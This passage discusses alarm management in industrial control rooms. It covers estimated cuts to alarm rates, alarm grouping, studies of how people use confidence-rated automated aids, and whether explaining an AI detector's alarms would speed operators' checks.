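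In a student dissertation, Snelgar examined six months of alarms at a site with no previous alarm management and identified changes that could cut the alarm rate by 40%. This figure is an estimate and was not measured on the improved system. A 40% cut would take a plant from 1,200 alarms a day to 720, which is still five times the recommended level.

Grouping can help more when one event sets off many detectors. It removed about 70% of the false positives in the sequence-to-sequence study of a water plant. The operator still needs to see which parts of the plant a group includes, or they could miss a second fault within it. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* also warns owners not to look only at the number of alarms, and provides a method for checking whether the most urgent alarms help operators understand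 what is happening.

Another proposal is to show operators how likely an alarm is to be true so that they can respond in proportion, but the measured effects are disappointing. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* gave people an aid that stated its certainty with every judgement. The aid had a sensitivity of 3 and would be right about 93% of the time on its own. People working with it performed nearly as badly as the least efficient strategies modelled in the study, and they used its judgements less effectively than pairs of people use each other's.

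*Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* reports that graded judgements from an automated aid helped no more than a plain yes or no. Its experiments also compared five formats for the aid's judgement: the raw signal, a confidence rating, a likelihood ratio, a verbal description, and words combined with a position on the screen. The aid improved performance, but people used it inefficiently in every format. The student pilots did no better with three levels of alert than with two.

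Graded alarms may still help an operator decide which alarm to open first, which these experiments did not test because participants judged one case at a time. If she had a dozen alarms waiting, sorting them by likelihood and possible harm would help her even if she interpreted each rating poorly.

Explanations could help by shortening each check. If showing which sensor disagreed with which prediction cut the handling time from ten minutes to two, and an operator received three alarms an hour, the average alarm would wait about seven seconds instead of five minutes. CISA and its partners encourage owners to look for tools that explain an AI system's decisions, but consider it an open question whether current techniques are adequate for industrial plants. A convincing explanation could also do harm by persuading operators to act on more false alarms than the 35% that the students accepted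 without one.
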